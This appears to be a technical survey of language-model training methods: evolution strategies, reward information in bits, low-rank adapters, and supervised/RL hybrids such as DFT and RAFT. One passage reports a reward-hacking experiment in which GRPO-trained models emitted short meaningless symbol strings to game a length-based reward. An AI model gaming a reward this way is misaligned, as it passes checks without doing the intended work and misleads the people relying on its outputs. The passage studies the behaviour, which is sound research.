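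The same cancellation happens in large models, because random changes to billions of weights all have almost the same length. To check whether poor copies still carry information, Dailey and colleagues tested 300 random directions at several noise scales on 800 problems. Directions that did relatively well at large scales also tended to do well at small ones.

Smaller changes to the weights produced more copies that beat the original, but training was slower. Accuracy on a set of problems jumps up and down with tiny changes to the weights, and these jumps hide the slope unless the changes are large enough. Moving only toward the best of the 30 copies also worked, but less well than the weighted average, so the method doesn't depend on picking the best copy.

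### How small the changes must be

Even with an unlimited population, ES estimates the slope of the fitness averaged over random changes, which can differ from the slope at the current weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that this difference disappears as networks grow, provided that the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. A random change to all the weights has a length of about σ√d, so under this condition the length shrinks even as d grows. The proof assumes that the fitness is smooth near the current weights, though it may have jumps further away, and that its gradient does not grow with network size.

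A fitness with one special weight shows why the rate matters. Multiply that weight by the sum of the squares of a million other weights, all currently 0. The true derivative for the special weight is 0. Under random changes, each of the million squares averages σ², so the average ES estimate is 1,000,000 × σ²:

| Noise scale | Average estimate | True derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
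| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0 |

Here 1/√d is about 0.001. Sarkar and colleagues describe three cases. Below the critical rate, the ES estimate converges to the ordinary derivative. At the critical rate, an error of fixed size can remain. Above it, the estimate can grow without limit, even for smooth functions like this one.

The theorem concerns the average update, so updates from a small population can still be noisy. It also gives no exact threshold for a particular model. But with 7 billion weights and a noise scale of 0.001, as in the fine-tuning experiments, σ√d is about 84, so the change is not vanishingly small.

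When a model always picks its most probable token, the ordinary derivative of a pass-or-fail reward is zero almost everywhere, so an ES estimate that converged to it would be useless. ES can learn from such a reward only because its changes to the weights are large enough to alter some answers. For a smooth loss, the theorem implies that ES recovers on average the gradient that backpropagation would compute, while treating the loss as a black box.

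### Fine-tuning on rewards

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, using the same ES settings for all of them but searching for the best reinforcement-learning settings for each model. The first version of their study, from September 2025, compared ES with one implementation of PPO and GRPO. A revision in February 2026 added a second implementation of GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO. The table gives the best accuracy from each set of baselines:

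| Model | Untrained | Original baselines | Added baselines | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

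ES has the highest accuracy in every row, but the added baselines greatly weaken one of the original conclusions. The first version used results on the smallest model as evidence that ES can train models too weak for reinforcement learning. A better implementation of reinforcement learning came within a point of ES's accuracy on that model.

A second experiment tested for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The reward depended only on how close a response was in length to the shortest correct answer, not on whether the response was correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A stronger penalty prevented this. ES showed no reward hacking in its four runs per setting, even without a penalty, and its rewards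 varied much less between runs.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that sampling every token gives GRPO many opportunities to produce a rewarded symbol by chance. They also argue that ES favors solutions that still score well after random changes to the weights, whereas a fragile trick would not. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment used one model and one very simple reward. The ES update does not distinguish a high score earned as intended from one obtained by hacking the reward, so it would reinforce a hack that survived random changes like any other behavior.

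#### Replications and criticism

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the same ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 3 or 4 points. Its lead was much larger on Countdown with Llama 3.2 1B, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES reached 15.2%. The ES figure is close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues reported, but the GRPO figure is more than double their best baseline. The two studies evaluated their models differently, but this again suggests that the size of ES's advantage depended on weak baselines.

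Other comparisons are more favorable to ES. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks, and after 300 steps ES beat GRPO on all of them, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation to train a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. GRPO raised the model's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 47.7% to 52.9%, and ES raised it to 49.9%. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 78.9% of problems after ES training and 78.0% after GRPO training. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), an article from Cognizant, where most of the original developers work, describes ES as competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematics, a more modest result than on Countdown.

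Researchers disagree about whether the large random movement of the weights damages other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell by about 10% during Countdown training with ES but stayed stable with GRPO. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, training on four tasks in a row lowered general knowledge scores by 3.7 points with ES and raised them by 0.8 with GRPO. But ES improved instruction-following by 2.2 points, while GRPO reduced it by 1.3. Ba and colleagues found little general forgetting and attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on only 200 training examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so their results don't rule out overfitting as the cause.

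### Black-box training on a differentiable loss

ES needs only a score for each copy, and the next-token loss can serve as that score. Sarkar and colleagues used ES with this loss to pretrain a language model from scratch. Pretraining needed far larger populations than fine-tuning, so they developed EGGROLL, a more efficient way to change the weights.

Most of a network's weights form tables that multiply their inputs. Changing every entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 table independently takes about 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL instead draws one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in total, and multiplies each row's number by each column's number to get a change for every entry. All the copies can then share the large multiplication by the original table, and each adds a correction that takes little computation. With large populations and models with billions of weights,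 this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES. Each change has a very restricted pattern, but averaging many of them removes that restriction.

The pretrained model was a small recurrent network that read text one character at a time and carried forward a summary of what it had read. It had six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and stored its weights as 8-bit integers. Its only nonlinear operation was clipping numbers that went outside the 8-bit range. Sarkar and colleagues trained it with populations from 2 to 1,048,576, always using 16 text sequences per step. The largest populations did best, and a population of 2 did far worse.

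The best test loss with ES was 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, reached 3.58. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 9.5% and 8.4% for the correct next character, so both models were weak. The experiment shows that a method that never computes a derivative of the network can train on the standard pretraining loss. It doesn't show that ES learns more from text than backpropagation does, because the architectures and number formats also differed, and the Transformer used plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive optimizers that usually train Transformers better. The largest ES run also took about 180 times as many GPU hours.

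Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to repair a 7-billion-weight model after rounding its weights to 8-bit integers. The fitness measured how closely the rounded model's next-token probabilities matched the original model's on worked mathematics solutions. The rounded model could solve none of the test problems at first, but training restored its ability to solve some of them.

Zeroth-order optimization, a related approach, was already used for supervised fine-tuning before the recent interest in ES. MeZO, a method from 2023, estimates the slope along a single random direction by comparing the loss when a random change is added to the weights with the loss when it is subtracted. The −w² example did the same, and Ba and colleagues note that ES with such pairs is algebraically identical to this estimate. MeZO is attractive because fine-tuning a model with it takes little more memory than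 running the model. Sarkar and colleagues report that such methods perform about as well as full fine-tuning on supervised tasks, but their result with a population of 2 suggests that a single pair is too noisy for pretraining.

The benefit of pairing also depends on the task. Ba and colleagues found that pairing reduced noise in sentiment classification, where both copies of the model process the same fixed text and their shared errors cancel. It gave no advantage on mathematics problems, where the two copies soon write different answers, so their scores share less noise.

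*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combines random weight changes with backpropagation. Randomly changed copies of the model generate the answers, which makes the answers more varied. The method then updates the central model by backpropagating through the log-probabilities of those answers, an update that resembles GRPO's.

The estimator and the kind of feedback are therefore separate choices. When ES trains on the next-token loss, the correct token still comes from the text and the model still generates nothing, as in ordinary pretraining. But the update uses only one number for each copy of the model, as it would with a verifier's reward. A verifier's reward can't be backpropagated, because it has no useful derivative. If the use of a derivative alone defined a learning mode, switching from backpropagation to ES would put pretraining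 in the same mode as reinforcement learning, even though the text, targets and loss hadn't changed.

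## How much each kind of feedback tells the learner

When evolution strategies train on text, they reduce all the correct tokens in a batch to one score per copy of the model. The information lost can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used this measure to argue that an hour of reinforcement learning offers a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining.

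### Bits per answer and bits per token

Learning that something with probability p is true provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. If the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.1, finding "blue" in the text provides 3.3 bits. This equals the next-token loss of 2.30 divided by ln 2, which converts the loss to bits.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the usual calculation averages over the two possible results. With a pass rate of p, a pass provides log₂(1/p) bits and a failure provides log₂(1/(1 − p)), so

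average information = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This average is the entropy of the result, and it never exceeds 1 bit. Here are both quantities for several values of p:

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from the label | Bits from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row describes an untrained model that assigns equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens. For this model, the label provides about 92,000 times as much information as the reward.

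Long rollouts widen the difference, because thousands of tokens share one reward. Ord puts the upper limit for pretraining at about 16 bits per token. It falls to about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of training, when the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens that ends in a pass or a fail provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent might generate a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour or two, and would then receive less than 0.000001 bits per token.

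Ord checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² weights and 10¹³ training tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per weight, that is 3 bits per token. But networks hold much less information than their file size. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured just under 4 bits per weight in a small model. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only about 0.4 bits per training token, which is still thousands of times the figure for a long rollout.

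Ord describes his numbers as upper bounds, because a model may not learn all the information it receives. He adds that a graded score could carry more than one bit, and that much of what pretraining teaches has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

### Comparing the same thing on both sides

In the last row of the table, where the pass rate is 0.9, the reward appears to provide three times as much information as the right answer. That is impossible for a question with only one right answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess will pass.

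The label column gives the surprise of one particular answer when it is correct, while the reward column averages over both the cases where that answer is correct and the cases where it is wrong.

When a question has only two possible answers, a pass-or-fail reward provides as much information as the label. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 and "no" a probability of 0.9, and the right answer is "yes". The label provides 3.3 bits. With a reward, the model passes if it samples "yes" and fails if it samples "no". Either result shows that the right answer is "yes", so the reward also provides 3.3 bits. The table's 0.47 averages over both possible right answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, and the label has the same average: 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47.

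The label and the reward contain the same information here, but ordinary training methods make better use of the label. The label raises the logit of "yes" by 0.9 times the step size, while a failure on "no", with a baseline of 0.1, raises it by only 0.01 times the step size.

When there are more than two possible answers, a failure rules out only the one the model tried. In the four-token example, failing with "loud" raises the probability of "blue" from 0.1 to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, which provides 0.74 bits of information. Failing with "grey" provides 0.32 bits. Averaged over everything the model might sample, the reward provides 0.85 bits, compared with 3.3 for the label. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, a failure provides only 0.00001 bits, so the first row of the table is still correct.

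The correction therefore removes the apparent advantage of rewards at high pass rates, but labels still tell the learner much more when there are many possible answers and the right one is unlikely.

The correction also assumes a single right answer. A program or a proof can succeed in many ways, so one sample solution doesn't show whether a different one would pass. Much of the surprise in a sample solution also comes from its wording rather than its method.

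### How much a small adapter can hold

If each rollout provides at most one bit, reinforcement learning shouldn't need to change much in the weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to each table of weights the product of two thin, trainable tables. At rank 1, each thin table is a single row or column, so the adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 table has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table.

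The one-bit limit follows from the form of the score-function gradient, which multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. The learner can compute the log-probability gradient from its own weights and the sampled text, without the reward. All the new information about the reward therefore comes from the advantage, and multiplying it by a vector with billions of entries doesn't add any more.

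Thinking Machines applied the limit of one bit per sample to a run with about 10,000 problems from MATH and 32 samples per problem, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters and could hold about 6 million bits, based on a figure of 2 bits per parameter from earlier research. The 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero would give at most 5.3 million bits, which would also fit in a small adapter.

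Even 320,000 bits is probably too high. If a problem has one right answer, grading 32 attempts can have at most 33 outcomes, because either one of up to 32 different answers is right or none is. The grades therefore provide at most log₂ 33, or about 5, bits per problem, and about 50,000 bits over the whole run.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, which used the best learning rate for each setup, rank-1 adapters performed as well as training all the weights on MATH and GSM8K. Training on DeepMath, a larger and harder set, progressed almost identically at every rank. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind after a certain number of steps, starting with the lowest ranks.

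The bit count predicts these results, but it may not be the reason for them. In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with three kinds of reward, which graded the final answer, each reasoning step or each token. A rank-1 adapter roughly matched full training in all three cases, although rewards that carry more information should need larger adapters if the bit count is the reason. With token-level rewards, for example, accuracy was 42.7% at rank 1 and 42.0% after training all the weights.

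Gernitis concludes that the difficulty of optimization, rather than the amount of information, determines how large an adapter has to be. The runs may have been too short to show this, since they generated only 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens each, or at most about 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter on this model has roughly 1.1 million parameters and can store about 2 million bits, so even the token-level rewards may not have provided enough information to fill it.

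Factors other than capacity also matter. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 79.3% on difficult mathematics problems with adapters of ranks 1 and 4, 73.1% at rank 64 and only 4.7% at rank 128. Too little capacity can't explain why accuracy collapsed in the larger adapters. However, the runs used a single random seed, and Thinking Machines found no such collapse.

#### Thirteen parameters

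In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used far smaller updates. They fixed a few directions in which the weights could change, then trained only the distance to move along each. GRPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

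Part of the gain from 76% may come from learning the expected answer format, because the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training in the paper's second experiment. That experiment used harder training problems. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. The 13 parameters, which take up 208 bits, therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, given everything the pretrained model already contained.

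That number measures how small a useful change can be, not how much information the rewards delivered. It may also depend on the model and the subject. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

#### Measuring the stored bits

Tan and colleagues directly compared what the two kinds of training store. They first measured capacity by training adapters to memorize random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern that would help predict them, so any improvement in prediction must come from stored information. On a small model, LoRA adapters held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter.

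The researchers then trained a rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy. To measure how much each model had stored about its specific training examples, they compared how well it predicted the training answers and unseen ones, correcting for differences in difficulty between the two sets. The supervised model had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and the GRPO model about 57.

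In another task, some training questions had random codes as answers, which the model could not work out from the question. With supervised fine-tuning, the model stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit codes. With GRPO, it stored no information from either. It never sampled a correct eight-digit code, so it never received a reward for one.

The results for the two-digit codes show that a model can receive information without storing much of it. GRPO sampled 1,536 answers for each code that appeared 64 times in the training data, and between 0 and 10 of them were correct. A single correct answer reveals the entire code, but even for the code that the model guessed correctly 10 times, the surprise of the right answer fell by only 0.48 bits.

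Reinforcement learning can store long answers despite the one-bit limit. In the addition task, the model already produced most of the correct answers, and GRPO made those whole answers more likely. The limit matters most for facts that the model would almost never guess.

### Few bits that all concern the task

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model on a task within tens or hundreds of steps, far fewer than pretraining would need, which seems odd if rewards provide so little information. One reply to Ord's argument is that only the bits that concern the task should count. In a 1,000-token solution at 1 bit per token, most of the 1,000 bits concern phrasing, notation and the order of interchangeable steps, and the next-token loss trains the model on all of these. A pass or a fail provides only one bit, but that bit concerns whether the solution works.

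Morris and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, which they call "signal separation", for their small adapters. Features that help an answer succeed are correlated with the reward, while irrelevant features are not. As the model generates new samples, the useful part of the update accumulates and the rest cancels out. A fixed set of sample solutions doesn't show which features matter, so the model has to learn them all during supervised fine-tuning.

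The reply applies more clearly to the reward than to the update. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the effects of irrelevant word choices cancel out only over many rollouts. In supervised training they may not cancel out at all, because if the sample solutions consistently use a different style from the model's, every example pushes the model towards that style.

Measurements support some parts of this explanation. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared how much real updates and random updates of the same length change a model's next-token predictions. Leverage is the real update's effect divided by the random update's effect. Among released models, mostly from the Olmo 3 family, leverage was about 0.8 to 0.95 for two long stretches of pretraining, about 5.5 for supervised fine-tuning and between 388 and 1,508 for reinforcement learning. The pretraining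 stretches moved the weights by more than a third of their total length, while reinforcement learning from the base model moved them by about a thousandth.

This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes a short, precise change, while much of the movement in late pretraining resembles a random walk. But the precision isn't specific to rewards, since direct preference optimization, which trains on an ordinary loss, had leverage between 378 and 22,570. Leverage also counts every change in the predictions, whether or not it helps with a task. In most of Shiromani's controlled runs with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, leverage fell as the updates grew longer, so the comparison favors stages that stop early.

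Rewards that contain no information can also improve a model, which is harder to explain by counting bits of any kind. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards between 0 and 1. Training on 100 mathematics problems raised its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Training on 10,000 varied prompts barely helped on one benchmark and reduced accuracy on another.

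They attribute the gains to the answers the model already tended to give. Random rewards most often reinforce the answers a model samples most often, and for this Qwen model those answers were frequently correct. When a supervised fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 was trained the same way, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%. A quick gain from reinforcement learning therefore does not prove that the model learned much from the rewards.

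The speed of improvement, the small adapters and the high leverage are measured results. The claim that irrelevant next-token gradients overwhelm the useful ones is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments separated the useful and irrelevant parts of a gradient. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers is a closer test, since it keeps the model's style and changes the objective.

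Ord's explanation for the success of reinforcement learning is also a conjecture. He suggests that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining builds broad ability because its text covers many subjects. If so, more reinforcement learning should raise scores on the trained tasks but bring fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The signal-to-noise explanation leads to much the same prediction, since rewards for only certain tasks provide little information about others.

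### Why pretraining comes first

Even if all the information in a reward concerns the task, a model learns little from it when it almost never succeeds. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer. In practice it would fail every time, and each failure would rule out only one of an enormous number of answers. A label is useful from the start because it provides the correct token, however low a probability the model gave it. Pretraining on such labels can therefore raise the pass rate from near zero to a level where rewards become informative.

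Clay and colleagues tested the role of the pass rate by training models to produce one exact line from a film. The reward was 1 for the line and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for rambling. They also trained versions that had first seen the line in supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model produced it before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Before | After | Before, with supervised training first | After, with supervised training first |
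|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |

Qwen3-8B is the largest of these models, but it never produced the line and so learned nothing from the reward. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then learned the line almost perfectly.

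A starting rate of 3.5% isn't a general threshold, though. On a single problem from the 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% and reached only 10.2%. After supervised training on the correct answer, it started at 26.6% and reached 85.9%.

One way to raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning is to train on task-like text, which makes useful behavior more common in the model's own samples. Ordinary web pages contain few examples of an agent using tools or correcting a long chain of reasoning, so developers add such material in midtraining, as Olmo 3's developers did with instructions and worked reasoning. The next-token loss provides many bits of feedback, so this stage can improve the model until it succeeds often enough to learn from the few bits in the rewards.

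A curriculum instead changes the tasks, starting with problems the model sometimes solves and introducing harder ones as it improves. At a pass rate of 1%, a rollout provides an average of 0.08 bits about whether the model will succeed, compared with 1 bit at 50%. A curriculum also helps GRPO by reducing the number of groups that consist entirely of failures.

Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically. In a game such as Go, a program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, whether it plays at a beginner's level or better than any person. Each win or loss therefore provides close to the maximum of 1 bit of information throughout training. Mathematics problems don't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to adjust the difficulty in some other way.

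Partial credit can help even when the pass rate stays low. When Clay and colleagues rewarded five intermediate results on the AIME problem, the same model went from 3.9% to 92.2%. A version they had trained to avoid the correct answer still never reached it, but its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it learned the earlier steps. They designed these rewards for a single problem whose solution they already knew. It would be much harder to build a judge that gives equally accurate partial credit on thousands of problems.

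## Methods that mix supervised and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning and policy-gradient methods such as GRPO both move the model's parameters along the gradient of a text's log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a dataset and its gradient always has a weight of 1, while in reinforcement learning the model writes the text and the advantage is the weight. The two updates are so similar that some researchers treat supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning, and several widely used methods have features of both.

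### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the supervised update as an average over the model's own samples. Let y* be the reference response to a prompt, so that the supervised update is ∇ ln p(y*). Now suppose the model samples a response y and earns a reward of 1 if y matches y* exactly and 0 otherwise. Dividing each reward by the probability of the sample gives

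average of [reward / p(y) × ∇ ln p(y)] = p(y*) × 1/p(y*) × ∇ ln p(y*) = ∇ ln p(y*)

Only y* contributes, because every other response has a reward of 0. The factor 1/p(y) is an importance weight, which compensates for sampling from the model instead of the dataset.

In the four-token example, the model samples "blue" one time in ten. When it does, the update to the logits is 10 × (0.9, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4) = (9, −2, −3, −4). Every other sample gives an update of zero. The average update is (0.9, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4), which is the ordinary next-token update.

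Wu and colleagues argue that the importance weight explains why supervised fine-tuning often generalizes worse than reinforcement learning. When the model assigns the reference response a low probability, the weight becomes very large, which they say destabilizes training and causes overfitting.

But supervised training takes the response straight from the dataset instead of sampling it, so the weight of 10 and the one-in-ten chance of sampling "blue" never appear separately. Their product is 1, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the true token's logit stays between −1 and 0 however unlikely the token is. The rewriting does show that a policy gradient on the same matching reward is smaller by the factor p, so the unlikely tokens from which supervised fine-tuning learns most contribute almost nothing to it.

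### Weighting each token by its probability

The correction that Wu and colleagues propose, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss for each token by the probability the model gives that token. Backpropagation treats the multiplier as a constant. Since p ∇ ln p = ∇p, the method raises the probability of the reference token instead of its logarithm. The change is largest for unlikely tokens:

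| Probability of the true token | Push on its logit, ordinary loss | Push on its logit, DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The derivation applies to whole responses, but the probability of a long response is so small that multiplying by it removes nearly all of the training signal. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses this way, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.9% before training. Weighting each token by its own probability gave 31.6%. This token-level version is also a policy gradient, but for a different task. It equals the average update for one-token rollouts that each start from a point in the reference text and earn a reward of 1 for producing the next token in that text.

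They trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and reported these average scores:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on its own correct answers. DFT reached 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary loss on the same kind of data and 32.0% for GRPO.

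DFT did worse on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from real users, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT barely trains on facts the model hasn't learned, because the model gives them a low probability.

#### Criticism and refinements

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, found that the best loss depends on how much the model already knows. They measured this by the average probability the model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters. A loss essentially equivalent to DFT did better than the ordinary loss on mathematics, about as well on medical reasoning and worse on the puzzles.

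One of their comparisons casts doubt on the policy-gradient explanation. They kept the ordinary logarithmic loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. This version averaged 38.2% on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 36.5% for the DFT-like loss and 22.7% for the ordinary one. It still divides by the probability of every token it keeps, so it doesn't remove the supposed flaw. Much of DFT's gain therefore probably comes from ignoring low-probability tokens, many of which may reflect the style of the solutions.

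DFT also narrows a model's predictions. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) considered an idealized version in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, in which each step fully optimizes the loss before recomputing the weights. Each token's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times its frequency in the data. Suppose "blue" follows a phrase 60% of the time and "grey" 40%, and the model starts at 50% for each. After one step, the model gives 60% and 40%, which is where ordinary supervised training would stop. After ten steps, it gives "blue" 98%, and this approaches 100% with further steps.

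Real training takes much smaller steps, but the objective has the same tendency because DFT maximizes the chance of matching the data. Always predicting "blue" matches 60% of the time, while predicting the two words in their true proportions matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. *PriFT* (2026) shows this pattern in a trained model, where DFT quickly pushed many likely tokens towards a probability of 1 and left many unlikely ones near 0.

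Researchers have tried several refinements to limit the narrowing. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With 10,000 medical training examples, DFT lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 31.4% to 29.2%, but DFT with the penalty raised it to 42.0%. Hu and colleagues take the token weights from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the target no longer changes during training. They also give this copy the correct final answer, which raises the weight of tokens that make that answer more likely.

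*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) moves closer to reinforcement learning. For each problem, it combines one expert solution, three from a stronger model and four from the model being trained, and computes advantages within the group as GRPO does. It applies the probability weight only to tokens below a threshold. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it beat GRPO, DFT and supervised fine-tuning on all six benchmarks reported, but with DeepSeekMath-7B, ordinary supervised fine-tuning did better on two.

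### Training on the model's own correct answers

Another family of methods trains the model on text it generated itself. The model answers each problem many times, a verifier discards the failures, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the rest. Researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning or reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT).

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that the first update of supervised fine-tuning on correct answers points in the same direction as a REINFORCE update with no baseline and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. If 4 of 32 answers are correct, REINFORCE adds the log-probability gradients of those four and divides by 32, because the incorrect answers are included in the average with a reward of 0. Supervised fine-tuning divides the same sum by 4, so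 its update is eight times as long. A smaller step size would remove the difference.

This holds only while the current model generates the answers. If the model that generated a correct answer was ten times as likely to produce it as the model being trained, supervised fine-tuning gives that answer ten times the weight that the policy gradient would.

Corrêa and colleagues use the proof to argue that when people publish only the AI outputs that worked, and developers train on them, the selection acts as a reward that no developer designed. In their simulation, Qwen3 4B repeatedly attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains and trained on its valid plans. After five rounds, it solved 154 block-stacking tasks, up from 52, and 97 box-pushing puzzles, up from 33. The researchers kept only the shortest plan for each task and reused plans from earlier rounds, so the proof's exact equivalence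 does not fully cover the simulation.

#### What failures add

Leaving out the failures doesn't bias the first update, because a baseline never changes the average update. Over many updates, though, training without a baseline can settle on one option by chance, as Williams warned. For example, a model that already solves a problem every time by either of two methods can lose one of them. With a baseline, every advantage would be 0, so the model would keep both.

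Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared training on successes with several policy-gradient methods, tuning each one separately. RAFT++ is their version of RAFT with PPO's probability ratios and clipping. The table shows average scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 13.1% |
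| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Training on successes improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but the variety of the model's answers then fell quickly, and GRPO overtook it. GRPO outperformed REINFORCE mostly because it skips prompts where every answer is wrong, since all the advantages for such a prompt are zero. The version of REINFORCE tested used rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, so it lowered the probability of every answer to these prompts without favoring any alternative.

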